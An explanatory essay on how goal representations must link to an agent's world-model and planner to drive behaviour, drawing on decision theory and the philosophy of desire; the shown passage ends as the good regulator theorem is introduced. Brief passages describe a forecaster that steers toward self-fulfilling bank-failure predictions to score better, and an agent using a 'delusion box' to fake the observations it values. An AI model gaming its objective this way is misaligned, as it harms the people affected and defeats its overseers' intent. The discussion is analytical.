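# How a goal must connect to an agent's world-model to direct its behaviour, and what happens when it does not

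## The parts of a planning agent and the links between them

A planning agent chooses what to do by predicting the outcome of each available action and comparing how good those outcomes are. Route-finding programs work this way, and people sometimes do too. The agent needs three parts. A *goal representation* marks some outcomes as better than others. A *world-model* represents the current state of the world and predicts what would follow from each action. A *planner* selects an action using those predictions and the goal representation's ranking of outcomes.

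An agent can represent an outcome as good and still do nothing to bring it about, because the goal representation lacks a link to its predictions or to its choice of action. The agent then has a *disconnected goal*, and something else drives its behaviour. The *operative goal* is the goal representation that does drive action, so changing it changes the behaviour to match. It may differ from the *stated objective*, which is the goal that the agent reports or that its designers wrote down for it.

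### Goal, world-model and planner

The standard way to write down a goal is a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. *Values*, an online introduction to how agents represent their goals, treats this as an idealisation, since most things one might call agents contain no such function and rely on some other representation. The weakest candidate is a bare ranking of outcomes, which is not enough to guide a choice once the agent is unsure what will happen. Suppose a room is cool, and lighting an old boiler is equally likely to warm the room or to burst a pipe and leave it freezing. Two agents both rank warm above cool and cool above freezing, and both score warm at 1 and freezing at 0, so the gamble is worth 0.5 to each. If one scores cool at 0.3, it should light the boiler, but if the other scores cool at 0.8, it should not.

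*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from video generators to physics simulators, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The sense here is narrower, since the model must predict the results of actions, but it does not have to be complete. A weather model, for example, leaves out nearly everything about the atmosphere except what bears on the forecast. But an agent can plan only for goals about things its model includes, which is why *Values* says that an agent's values must be specified in terms of its world-model.

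A planner also differs from a *policy*, Zhu's term for any mapping from an agent's task and observations to its actions. Planning is one way to arrive at a policy, but a fixed habit is also a policy and involves no predicting or comparing.

The rule that joins the three parts is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) × U(s)

Here a is an action open to the agent, and s is a possible outcome. U(s) is the utility of s, and P(s | do(a)) is the probability, according to the world-model, that s would occur if the agent performed a. Multiplying the two for each outcome and adding up the products, as Σₛ indicates, gives an average of the utilities weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of studying for an exam. The expected utility of studying is the chance of passing if one studies, times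 the value of studying and passing, plus the chance of failing if one studies, times the value of studying and failing.

### A heater, and why doing differs from observing

Take an agent that can switch a heater on or off. U is 1 if the room is warm and 0 if it is not. The world-model puts the probability of a warm room at 0.9 with the heater on and 0.2 with it off. Then

EU(on) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

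EU(off) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

and the agent switches the heater on.

The "do" distinguishes the formula from an ordinary conditional probability, P(s | a), which is the probability of s among the cases in which a happens, for whatever reason it happens. In *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021), Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the "do" notation, lists the absurdities that follow from using conditional probabilities to choose actions. Patients would avoid the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

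The agent with the heater can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it learned its probabilities by watching the previous tenant, and it cannot see the weather. Four days in five are cold. On a cold day the room never gets warm without the heater, and gets warm seven times in eight with it. On a mild day the room is warm either way. Averaged over all days, the probability of a warm room is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.9 with the heater on and 0.2 with it off, as above. But the tenant ran the heater on every cold day and no mild ones, so in the agent's records the room was warm on 87.5% of the days when the heater was on and on every day when it was off. An agent that wanted a warm room and fed those frequencies into the rule would leave the heater off, and the room would be cold four days out of five.

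The "do" removes the error by treating the action as an *intervention*, which means setting one part of a system from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention on a variable as overriding its usual causes while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, this means erasing the arrows into the variable. Once the agent controls the switch, the weather no longer affects it, so the heater being on is no longer a sign of a cold day.

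Passive observation is most misleading when a controller is already working well. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller, similar to a room thermostat, that adjusts its output to hold one variable steady against random disturbances. The output directly causes the variable, yet the correlation between the two was 0.002. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable. Similarly, someone who only recorded the heating and the temperature in a well-heated house could conclude that the heating doesn't affect the temperature.

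Pearl holds that causal models have settled which probability belongs in the rule. The rival view, evidential decision theory, keeps the ordinary conditional probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where the two views lead to different choices. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. It makes her likely to eat a banana, worth 1 to her, and likely to get a migraine, worth −20, but the banana does not contribute to the migraine. Conditioning on her choice gives an expected utility of about −12 for eating the banana and −2.4 for abstaining, so she should abstain, even though the banana is harmless. Treating the choice as an intervention gives −4.2 and −5.2, so she should eat it. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she should not regard her choice as a symptom of the deficiency, and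 then the two calculations agree. It remains open whether a deliberating agent always has grounds to see its choice that way. The heater example does not depend on the answer, since an agent that knows its switching is independent of the weather gets 0.9 and 0.2 from both calculations.

### Four links

The heater calculation relies on four connections that the arithmetic takes for granted.

1. *Reference.* The goal refers to something in the world-model: U scores warmth, and the model has a variable for warmth. If U scored cosiness instead, and nothing in the model stood for cosiness, no predicted outcome would have a value and the agent would have nothing to compare.
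2. *Dependence.* The model shows warmth depending on the switch. If it gave a probability of 0.55 for both positions, on and off would tie, and the agent might as well toss a coin.
3. *Selection.* The planner uses U when it chooses. A planner that ranked actions by the electricity bill would leave the heater off, however accurate the predictions and however strongly U favoured warmth.
4. *Tracking.* The model's variable follows the real room. If someone moves the heater and its sensor next door, the sums come out as before, the agent switches the heater on, and its own room stays cold.

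Reference, dependence and selection are relations inside the agent, so someone who could read its workings could check whether they are present. Tracking is a relation between the agent and the world, so inspecting the agent alone cannot confirm it. A missing dependence is not always a fault. An agent that values sunshine and correctly predicts that none of its actions will produce any has a *wish*, a state in which an agent values an outcome but does not link it to any way of bringing it about. The converse is a *bare thought*, a representation that helps cause an outcome the agent does not value.

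Reference is hard to secure when the agent has to learn its world-model. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the designer must then write the utility function U before the model exists, as a description to match against structures the agent will learn later. The description may match none of them. Defining U over the agent's observations avoids this problem but creates a worse one, because the agent may be able to alter what it observes. Hibbard uses Ring and Orseau's term "delusion box" for a device that lets it do so. An agent that values only warm readings has a reason to use the box to produce them, whether or not the room is warm.

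All four links appear in robots that plan from a picture of the finished task. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) examines systems of this kind, which compress each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predict how actions change it. The planner encodes the goal picture in the same way, runs many candidate action sequences through the model, and picks the one whose predicted end state is closest to the goal's latent state. This distance serves as U, except that smaller values are better.

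Such a comparison makes sense only if the goal and the predictions are lists of the same kind. *Grounded World Model* (2026) handles the harder case of a goal given as a sentence. It uses a fixed readout to map both the sentence and the imagined future into one space, where the planner can compare them. The predictions depend on the actions because the predictor receives the actions as input. Zhu contrasts models of this kind with passive ones, which learn how scenes usually unfold. A purely passive model would forecast the same future for every plan. The choice of plan can depend on the goal through a single term. In the planner of *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the goal image enters only through the cost that ranks the candidate plans. Without that cost, the robot would still store the goal image but would no longer act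 on it.

Hara and Suzuki measured something close to tracking. In one of their tasks, a robot stacks cubes, and a trial succeeds only if the hand ends within 2 cm of its position in the goal image, a tolerance they chose. They used linear regression to estimate the hand's position from the latent state, and the median error was 3.2 cm. Three other image encoders had errors from 2.1 to 4.0 cm. A more elaborate readout might have recovered the position more accurately. But if the latent state is as coarse as this suggests, a plan that succeeds and a plan that narrowly fails can get almost the same score.

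### Three senses of "must"

The claim that a goal must be tied to a world-model and to choice can be about definition, causes or competence. Each version of the claim needs its own kind of evidence.

Action-based theories of desire imply that a state with no tie to action is, by definition, not a goal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, for John to desire that Janet love him is for John to be disposed to do whatever he believes is likely to make her love him. He may never do any of it, since he may want something else more, or be asleep. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of a desire as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to bring the outcome about if the agent's beliefs were true. Experiments cannot decide whether to accept such a theory. Philosophers test it against cases, and critics such as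 Dennis Stampe object that it counts as desires some dispositions that are not. The term "goal representation" leaves open whether a goal must be tied to action, since a state can mark an outcome as better whether or not any action follows.

The claim that a goal has no effect on behaviour without the links is causal, so the right evidence for it is an intervention on the agent itself. If we swap the utilities in the heater agent, so that a cold room scores 1 and a warm one 0, the expected utilities become 0.1 for on and 0.8 for off. If the agent now turns the heater off, its utility function was determining the choice; if it keeps heating, something else was. The change must be one that should reverse the choice. Multiplying both original utilities by five gives expected utilities of 4.5 for on and 1 for off, so an experimenter would learn nothing from seeing the heater stay on. Only observing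 the agent gives weak evidence, for the same reason that the tenant's records did. A lamp labelled "goal: warm room" that lights up whenever the heater runs correlates perfectly with heating but doesn't cause it. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks therefore alter a representation and check whether the network's actions change to match.

An agent can act on its goal without doing so competently. Success rates are the obvious evidence of competence, and better representations do not always raise them. When Hara and Suzuki retrained their cube-stacking model with a penalty for losing the hand's position, the readout error fell from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm, but the success rate went from 30.1% to 28.8%, a difference within chance. It rose, by about five points, only when the penalty covered the cube as well as the hand. Training a model to represent a quantity precisely does not ensure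 that differences in that quantity have much effect on the distance used to rank plans. In a second system, built on a ready-made image encoder, the penalty for the hand alone raised success by seven points, so the results give no simple rule for choosing the penalty.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that does well enough across a wide range of multi-step goals must have a predictive model of its environment, in the sense that one could compute the model from the agent's choices. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a related result for agents that cope with many changes in their surroundings. Richens and colleagues are explicit that their theorem establishes that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan, so whether it does needs separate evidence. Their theorem also does not apply to the heater.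 They conclude that agents that aim only at the next state need no world-model, and an agent with one switch and one unchanging goal could follow the rule "heater on" and keep the room as warm as any planner would.

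## Wishes without power and thoughts without value

People want things they can do nothing to make more likely, such as their team winning or an illness never having happened. These wants are wishes in the sense defined above. Philosophers disagree about whether wishes are desires, and the answer depends on how closely valuing something has to be tied to acting on it.

### Wish and choice

Aristotle separates wishing from choosing in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People can wish for the impossible, such as immortality, or for something possible that their own efforts could not bring about, such as a particular athlete's victory. Nobody chooses either, because we choose only what we think we could bring about ourselves. We cannot change the past either, and in Book 6 Aristotle remarks that no one chooses to have sacked Troy.

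Aristotle adds that a wish concerns the goal more, while a choice concerns what leads to it. We wish to be healthy, and we choose the actions that will make us healthy. His "wish" is therefore broader than the term as used here, because deliberation can start from a wish for health. If the wish is for immortality, deliberation never reaches an action.

In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), Kant describes desire as the power to cause objects by means of one's representations of them. He calls this activity choice if the agent is conscious that the action can produce the object, and a wish if the agent is not.

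For both philosophers, the boundary depends on what the agent believes. A fan convinced that his lucky scarf decides matches can choose to wear it so that his team wins. A prisoner who doesn't know that the cell door is unlocked can only wish to be outside. Of the four links, a wish lacks dependence, which is a relation inside the agent's model. The fan has that link, but his model does not track the world.

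Kant also describes contemplative pleasure, in which someone enjoys a mental representation without desiring its object or caring whether it exists. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, adds that people even enjoy imagining things that would horrify them if they happened. A reader can enjoy a fictional murder without wishing for a real one. So enjoying the thought of an outcome is not the same as marking that outcome as better.

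Kant defines desire as the power to cause its object. In a 1788 review, August Wilhelm Rehberg questioned how a wish could be a desire under this definition. *Dutifully Wishing* (Englert, 2017) traces Kant's answer through two versions of a footnote to the *Critique of the Power of Judgement*. In the first, from about 1789, Kant treats wishing as a failure of the faculty of desire, of interest only to psychologists. He complains that novels encourage it and says that morality should warn against it. He left this footnote out of the first edition, then included a revised version without the warning in the second edition, in 1793. There he concedes only that nobody could produce the objects of mere wishes "by their means alone". He also holds that every wish represents itself as a cause of its object, even though the wisher knows that the cause is inadequate.

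Englert argues that Kant had come to see wishing as partly effective. By 1793 Kant held that humanity has a collective duty to work towards the highest good, an ethical community that no individual could bring about. Each person therefore needs some way of willing an end beyond their own power. Englert thinks that moral wishing, a standing wish to be worthy of such a community, fills this role. It directly affects the wisher's character. Someone who keeps the wish alive is more ready to act well when the occasion comes, and if enough people do the same, the community comes closer. An idle wish has no such effect. For example, a painter who has already submitted a picture to a competition may long for first prize, but the longing does not influence the judges.

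The changes to the footnote are clear, but Englert offers the explanation for them as a conjecture. Even the revised version calls such desires fantastic and says that the wisher can expect no success. Moral wishing leaves the original wish powerless, but it adds a nearer goal that the person can do something about, a better character, and this indirectly benefits the distant goal. A person who kept wishing for that reason would be choosing a means, though a slow and uncertain one.

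### Wanting and trying to get

The modern debate often starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get," quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). Her book *Intention* (1957) describes a dog that smells meat behind a door and scratches at the edges, which shows what it wants. Anscombe was describing wanting that shows itself in action, and she set aside idle wishes and hopes.

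People can want something without trying to get it, which is why the action-based theories described earlier require only a disposition to act. In some cases even that disposition is hard to find. A person might want never to have been born, or want pi to be a rational number. Roughley mentions a mother who wants her child to apologise without being prompted. She could easily get an apology, but anything she did to get it would count as prompting.

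An action-based theorist can reply that these are only wishes or idle speculation, not real desires. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, argues that a desire can be serious even if nothing could be done about it. Grief is the clearest example, because the bereaved want the dead person back while knowing this is impossible. But grieving people often do act on their grief, in ways that could not bring anyone back, so Milligan looks for a case with no associated behaviour at all. He imagines a man whose close friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is just H₂O. The man doesn't care about Torter, but he wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper he wants Torter to be H₂O. Milligan says this desire has a "borrowed seriousness", though it need not dispose the man to do anything, even to gaze sadly at the night sky.

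Galen Strawson pushed the separation further in *Mental Reality* (1994). He imagined the Weather Watchers, a race of intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs, emotions and desires, but their bodies are incapable of any behaviour, and they are "not even disposed to behave in any way" (Strawson, quoted on the blog Atheist Ethicist, 2018). A Watcher's desire for sun only makes it glad when the clouds part and disappointed when they close again.

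If the Watchers are possible, wanting something does not require a disposition to act. But the story alone cannot establish this, because Strawson stipulates that the Watchers have desires, and someone who thinks a desire is a disposition to act will deny that the description is coherent. Strawson's opponents can make a more interesting reply by accepting that the Watchers have desires and arguing that they also have dispositions to act.

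### Would the Weather Watchers act if they could?

*Defending the motivational theory of desire* uses this kind of reply, arguing that a person's desire for the temperature to drop still counts as a disposition to act provided that she would try to lower it if she came to believe that she could. A disposition can exist for years without showing itself. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and a paralysed man may still be disposed to wave to his friends. Perhaps the Weather Watchers also have dispositions to act, but lack the circumstances that would reveal them.

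Michael Smith, who holds an action-based theory, took the dispositional side in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998), a reply to Strawson. Strawson had already accepted that a creature might acquire a disposition to act if it changed in the right way, but held that this gives it only a disposition to acquire a disposition. According to Milligan, Smith regarded the difference between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one as a quibble.

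The difference matters for dispositions in general. A heap of sand is not fragile now, though the sand would become fragile if someone melted it and rolled it into a window pane. If we may imagine any change to a thing before asking what it would do, everything has every disposition. Milligan could then claim to be disposed to create universes, because he would do so if someone first turned him into a suitable god.

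So a dispositional theory needs limits on what may count as the triggering condition. Strawson proposed that the condition must not include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a pile of the chemicals in a human body would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, if it were first assembled into a person. Milligan adds that the condition must not include a change in the agent's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or which acts would produce them. His example is that Gandhi would presumably have attempted serial murder if he had come to believe that it was desirable and that the time was right. It would be absurd to conclude from this that Gandhi had a disposition to murder only slightly different from Jack the Ripper's.

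Milligan's second limit would defeat the dispositional defence in almost every case, because it forbids us to suppose that the person who wants cooler weather comes to believe she can produce it. But the Gandhi example supports only half of this limit. The claim about Gandhi is absurd because we had to change what he valued. If we hold someone's values fixed and change only her beliefs about means, we are not inventing a new character for her. A thirsty woman who doesn't know where the tap is would go to it if somebody told her, and this is a fact about her as she is now. She already has a general disposition to do what she thinks will get her water. Milligan would say that she has only a disposition to form a disposition to go to the tap. That may correctly describe her relation to the tap, but the theory needs only the general disposition.

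For ordinary people with ordinary wishes, then, the notion of a disposition still has content under this defence. The woman who wants the temperature to drop has a working planner that already uses her values to choose among the actions she believes are available. Her model contains no action that leads to cooler weather. If one were added, her planner would evaluate it by those values, as it does her other options.

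The Weather Watchers are different, because they have nothing that turns values into behaviour. Suppose one Watcher favours sun and we give it an arm, a button for sun and a button for rain. It will press the sun button if we connect the arm through a planner that picks the action with the highest expected value by the Watcher's own standards, and the rain button if the planner picks the action with the lowest. Nothing in the original Watcher settles which planner we should install. We could insist on the first because it suits a creature that wants sun, but then we are using the Watcher's desire to determine its disposition, so the disposition cannot also be what makes the state a desire.

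Strawson holds that a disposition to feel pleasure is what makes a state a desire. His sun-loving Watcher, for example, is disposed to enjoy the sun. Roughley accepts Strawson's argument that wanting doesn't require a disposition to act, but sees no reason to give pleasure a special status. He imagines the Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and privately note whether it meets them. For Roughley, to want something is to have an attitude that one could express by "Let it be the case that…", and action and pleasure are just its most common symptoms. He thinks the only capacity wanting requires is belief, since a creature can't want something to be the case unless it has some conception of things being the case.

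Roughley's view fits a goal representation that has no link to choice, but it also exposes a difficulty. Two Disaffected Watchers could have opposite wants, one for sun and the other to be rid of it. Both note the weather accurately, but they feel nothing and do nothing. The first labels sunny days "standard met" and the second labels them "standard not met", but if nothing further follows from either label, it is hard to say why the first means approval and the second disapproval. Roughley could reply that the attitude itself makes the difference. Still, an observer with full access to both creatures could not tell which was which unless the attitude had some other effect. Roughley lists several such effects that people's wants do have, such as making relevant information stand out and prompting fantasies. A state could plausibly lack any one of these effects and still be a want, but it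 is much less clear that it could lack all of them.

### Whether thought can move anything

Bare thoughts present the opposite case, and two of the best-known theories of motivation appear to leave no room for them.

Aristotle writes in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that thought by itself moves nothing, and that only practical thought, which aims at an end, can start an action. Choice needs both reasoning and desire. Similarly, in *On the Motion of Animals*, an object of thought starts movement only when it is an end that can be pursued through action, though the end need only seem good.

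David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone can never motivate any action of the will. Arithmetic lets a merchant work out what he owes, but it affects what he does only because he already wants to settle his debts. We can likewise learn by reasoning that one thing causes another, but if we are indifferent to both, the discovery gives us no motive to act.

These claims are about motives, so they allow a thought to have effects without an accompanying desire. Remembering an embarrassing moment, for example, can make a person blush. The interesting question is whether a thought can produce behaviour that looks like action when the person has no desire for the result.

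William James thought this happens constantly. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) he uses the term *ideomotor action* for movement that immediately follows the idea of it. In the middle of a conversation he notices dust on his sleeve and brushes it off without deciding to or pausing the conversation. He proposes that every representation of a movement tends to produce that movement, and does so fully unless a competing representation holds it back. He asks the reader to imagine crooking a finger while keeping it straight. The finger tingles but stays still because the reader is also thinking of it not moving. James says the finger bends once the reader drops that thought.

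These may not be bare thoughts. James presumably preferred a clean sleeve, and a reader who bends a finger has just agreed to try a demonstration. The evidence is also introspective, and people are not always good judges of whether they made a decision. James proposes a mechanism by which a representation could move the body without a desire for what it represents. Values still matter on his account, because an effort of will consists in keeping an idea in mind when other ideas compete with it.

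The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a clearer case from Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and this belief makes him serve that way, even though he wants to avoid a double fault. An action-based theory of desire has to count him as wanting one, because he does what he believes will produce it. Some philosophers respond by appealing to function. On the theories of Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, a desire is a state whose function is to bring about its own satisfaction, and a belief about a double fault does not have the function of causing one.

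Predictions can have the same effect through other people. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. The rumour is false when it starts, but the depositors make it true, even though none of them wants the bank to fail.

A small calculation shows how a forecaster could get caught up in this. Suppose it publishes a probability p that the bank will fail this week. If p is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 2%. If p is 30% or more, they panic and it fails with probability 99%. Write f(p) for the probability of failure once the forecast is out. A forecast is self-consistent when

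f(p) = p

and here two forecasts are, 2% and 99%. Now take a forecaster that adjusts p to match how often banks have failed after its earlier forecasts. If it starts at 10%, it will settle at 2%. If it starts at 50%, it will settle at 99%, and its record will look excellent while bank after bank collapses. It does not favour either result, and its starting point determines which one occurs. The high forecast is a bare thought in the sense used here.

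A forecaster that chose its forecasts for their effects would be a different kind of system. Suppose it tries to minimise its expected squared error, where the outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. For a self-consistent forecast p, this error is p(1 − p), which is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the alarming one. The forecaster does better by starting the panic, because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than an unlikely one. Its choice depends on the consequences of publishing, so it has an operative goal, which is accuracy. It brings about the bank's collapse as a means to that goal, without valuing the collapse for its own sake.

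In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), characters discuss whether a machine trained only to make accurate predictions would come to favour predictions that make themselves true, although nobody gave it a goal for the world. Such predictions can score better, but whether a trained system would select them for that reason depends on what the training rewards. If training uses only records of past events, the system's predictions could not have affected those events, so training does not reward a prediction for changing what happens. If the system makes live forecasts and training rewards the accurate ones, a prediction can earn a better score by influencing the outcome.

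### Davidson's climber

The cases so far lack either the value or the power. Even when both are present, so that a wish is for some outcome and also causes it, the agent may not be acting on the wish. Donald Davidson described such a case in *Freedom to Act* (1973).

A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his grip. The wish and the belief so unnerve him that his hands go slack and his partner falls. His wish and belief have brought about what he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally, and he may never have decided to let go.

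Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, one that leads from a mental state to the behaviour it favours by the wrong route. Three of the four links are in place. The wish refers to an outcome in the climber's model, the model represents that outcome as depending on his grip, and the model is accurate. The fourth link, selection, is missing, because the wish caused him to let go without making that the option he picked.

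The case also shows that the usual test for causation can mislead. The climber would have held on without the wish, so an experimenter who could only switch the wish on and off would find that his partner's fall depended on it, and might conclude that it was the climber's operative goal. A better experiment would change what he wants. Suppose he wants above all to keep his partner safe, and is horrified to realise how easily he could drop him. That thought could unnerve him just as badly, and his partner would still fall. The climber's behaviour depends on having an upsetting thought about the rope, and it does not change to suit his values.

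A deviant chain may also begin after the agent has acted. In another example Davidson discusses, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The shooting is intentional, and the deviation occurs between the shot and the death. It seems right to require that events roughly follow the agent's plan, though it is hard to say how closely. That requirement doesn't help with the climber, because he was not carrying out a plan.

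### Proposed repairs

Davidson concluded only that the mental states have to cause the behaviour in the right way, and he despaired of spelling out what that way is. Some philosophers take the problem as a reason to stop explaining intentional action by its causes. The notes to *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013) list several defenders of a non-causal approach that goes back to Anscombe. This approach has difficulty with cases where people have more than one reason for what they do. A man may have two good reasons to phone his mother, that she is lonely and that he needs money, but call her for only one of them. Davidson had argued in 1963 that the reason he acts on is the one that causes him to call, and it is not easy to explain the difference otherwise. The climber's case shows only that a wish can cause behaviour without being the reason for it, so causation may still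 be necessary.

The simplest repair is to require that an agent who acts on a wish first form an intention. This handles the original story, because the climber only wished to be rid of the weight. But suppose he does decide to let go, and the decision so appals him that his hands go slack before he can carry it out. His intention has caused what he intended, but he still hasn't let go intentionally.

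Something always comes between an intention and a movement, if only signals in the nerves and muscles. A theorist who adds that the intention must cause the movement directly, with nothing like nervous trembling in between, therefore has to explain why the signals are acceptable and the trembling is not. It is reasonable to answer that the signals are part of how people normally carry out intentions, but this doesn't explain what carrying out an intention is.

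Christopher Peacocke's *Holistic Explanation* (1979) offers a more promising repair, which builds on the experiment that changes what the climber wants. Peacocke requires the details of the behaviour to depend on the details of the intention. If a climber lowers his partner on purpose, he would have paid out the rope more slowly, or used his other hand, had he intended to. His movements don't depend on his intention like this when his nerves give way.

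Behaviour that adjusts to changes in both the goal and the model is much stronger evidence of selection than behaviour that adjusts to only one of them. Imagine a man whose hand shakes when he wants a warm room, and the shaking knocks the heater's switch on. When he wants the room cold, he is calm and the heater stays off. Reversing his desire reverses the result, as it would in the heater agent described earlier. To distinguish his shaking from a choice, we have to change his beliefs about the means. Suppose we rewire the switch so that a knock turns the heater off, and tell him so. An agent that wanted warmth and was choosing its actions would leave the switch alone, but the man's shaking hand will still knock it.

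Even then the requirement does not give a complete definition. Peacocke considered a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions from that person's brain and decides to produce exactly the movements the person intends. The movements match the intentions, but they seem to be the scientist's doing. Peacocke excluded the case by ruling out chains that run through another person's intentions. But if a machine did the scientist's job, we would probably call it an artificial limb and say that the person had moved. It is hard to see why replacing the scientist with a machine should matter so much if the movements depend on the person's intentions equally precisely in both cases.

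The appeal to function settles the tennis player's case but is not enough for the climber's. Unlike the player's belief, the climber's desire has the function of bringing about its object, and it did so. A functional theory must therefore add that the desire has to perform its function in the normal way, by guiding a choice. This is more informative than asking for the right way, because there may be a fact about what is normal for states that evolution or a designer produced. It is less helpful for a new kind of system that has no settled history of normal operation.

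The other main proposal compares desires with ordinary dispositions. *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* argues that recent work on dispositions can resolve the dispute over whether explanations of intentional action are causal, and that both sides are wrong to rely on Humean assumptions about causation. Its notes cite David Armstrong and Nomy Arpaly for the observation that deviance also occurs outside the mind. Suppose that a collector learns that a rare tablet is soluble, panics about the damp, and drops it into the fire while hurrying to move it. The tablet's solubility is part of the reason it was destroyed, but it did not dissolve. In the same way, the climber's grip loosened because of his desire, but the loosening was not a manifestation of that desire.

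The comparison makes the problem look less mysterious, since nobody thinks that tablets raise a special puzzle about agency. But chemistry can explain what dissolving is, and so why burning doesn't count. A theory of desire needs a similar account of how a desire manifests itself in action. Selection by a planner is one candidate, and it correctly excludes the climber, who never compared holding on with letting go. But it would also exclude the man who brushes dust from his sleeve during a conversation, if he made no prediction or comparison, even though he seems to have done it on purpose.

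## Whether steering by a goal requires a world-model

An agent clearly steers by a goal if it predicts outcomes and compares them. The man who brushes dust from his sleeve in mid-conversation, and the heater agent that keeps its room warm by following the rule "heater on", suggest that an agent can sometimes do so without prediction. But there is a good argument that a utility function does nothing without a model of the world, and several theorems appear to extend this to anything that controls its surroundings well. The strongest of these theorems covers only agents with multi-step goals, and it does not establish whether they use the model to plan.

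### An inscription on a box

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt, 2023) asked what determines the effects that a mind ultimately has on the world. "The whole mind" is a true but useless answer, just as pointing to a whole computer doesn't show where it performs addition. Benson-Tilsen wanted to find an element small enough that an outsider could rewrite it to change the mind's ultimate effects. He allowed that some minds may contain no such element.

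In *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, Benson-Tilsen calls this element the *telopheme*, from Greek roots for "goal" and "say". His example is the utility function of an idealised agent that stands apart from the world and can put it in any state, so the world ends up in whichever state the function scores highest. The function is compact compared with the behaviour it produces, and anyone who understands the agent's structure can see that the function determines the outcome. An outsider could redirect the agent by writing a new function, provided the outsider's descriptions of possible worlds translate faithfully into the agent's own, which Benson-Tilsen calls a "big if".

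A utility function has these powers only if the rest of the agent acts on it. Otherwise, he writes, it is "just an inscription on a box". He uses the term *telophore*, or goal-bearer, for the smallest supporting structure that gives the function these powers.

An agent's decision rule, such as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, cannot always be its telophore. That rule needs the probabilities P(s | do(a)), which an agent without a world-model cannot supply. An agent that starts with causal decision theory, which uses these probabilities, might also conclude that a different rule would serve it better and rewrite itself. The original rule then cannot be what connects the utility function to the agent's later effects.

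The telophore is still much less than the whole agent. We can know that a utility function steers an agent without knowing everything the agent believes, as long as we know that the agent predicts the consequences of its actions correctly, for example because it weighs a wide range of hypotheses against the evidence. Similarly, we can trust a theorem prover to reach valid conclusions without knowing what they will be. The telophore can also extend beyond the agent. If a person can modify a machine at any time, an explanation of how the machine's goal takes effect has to include why the person leaves that goal in place.

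Benson-Tilsen also considers an agent whose utility function is encrypted. The agent can decrypt the function and act on it, but outsiders cannot read it or write a new one without learning how the decryption works. He leaves open whether such a function is a telopheme. In the terms used here it is an operative goal, because replacing it with another encrypted function would change the agent's behaviour to match, although outsiders have no practical way to choose the replacement. In *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, Garcia (2024) proposes an untested design for the reverse case, an agent that can use part of its utility function but cannot inspect it.

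Benson-Tilsen says that humans do not have a telopheme, "at least not yet", although he suspects that nearly all minds have a telophore. His example is a person who has no children but has a drive to protect them. The drive becomes the pursuit of a goal only when there is a particular child to protect. A telopheme has to determine a mind's *ultimate* effects, so someone can have the operative goal of making lunch without containing any compact statement of where all her actions are leading.

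In notes added to the essay later, he doubts that the goal and its bearer can be separated so cleanly. He now sees the telophore as partly a preference about which preferences to have, such as a preference for turning a general drive into a particular attachment. A mind may also learn that the world does not contain the things its goal was about, and then it must decide what to want instead. He now counts the preferences that guide this decision as part of the telopheme. But if applying them takes the whole mind, there is no small element to rewrite, and he accepts that the idea of a telopheme would then be "just confused". The point about the box still holds, because it requires only that marking an outcome as good does not by itself produce an action.

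### The good regulator theorem

Benson-Tilsen's argument shows that a planner needs predictions, but other kinds of system might bring about an outcome without them. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that seems to rule this out, in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System."

A regulator responds to a system in order to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy,

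H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

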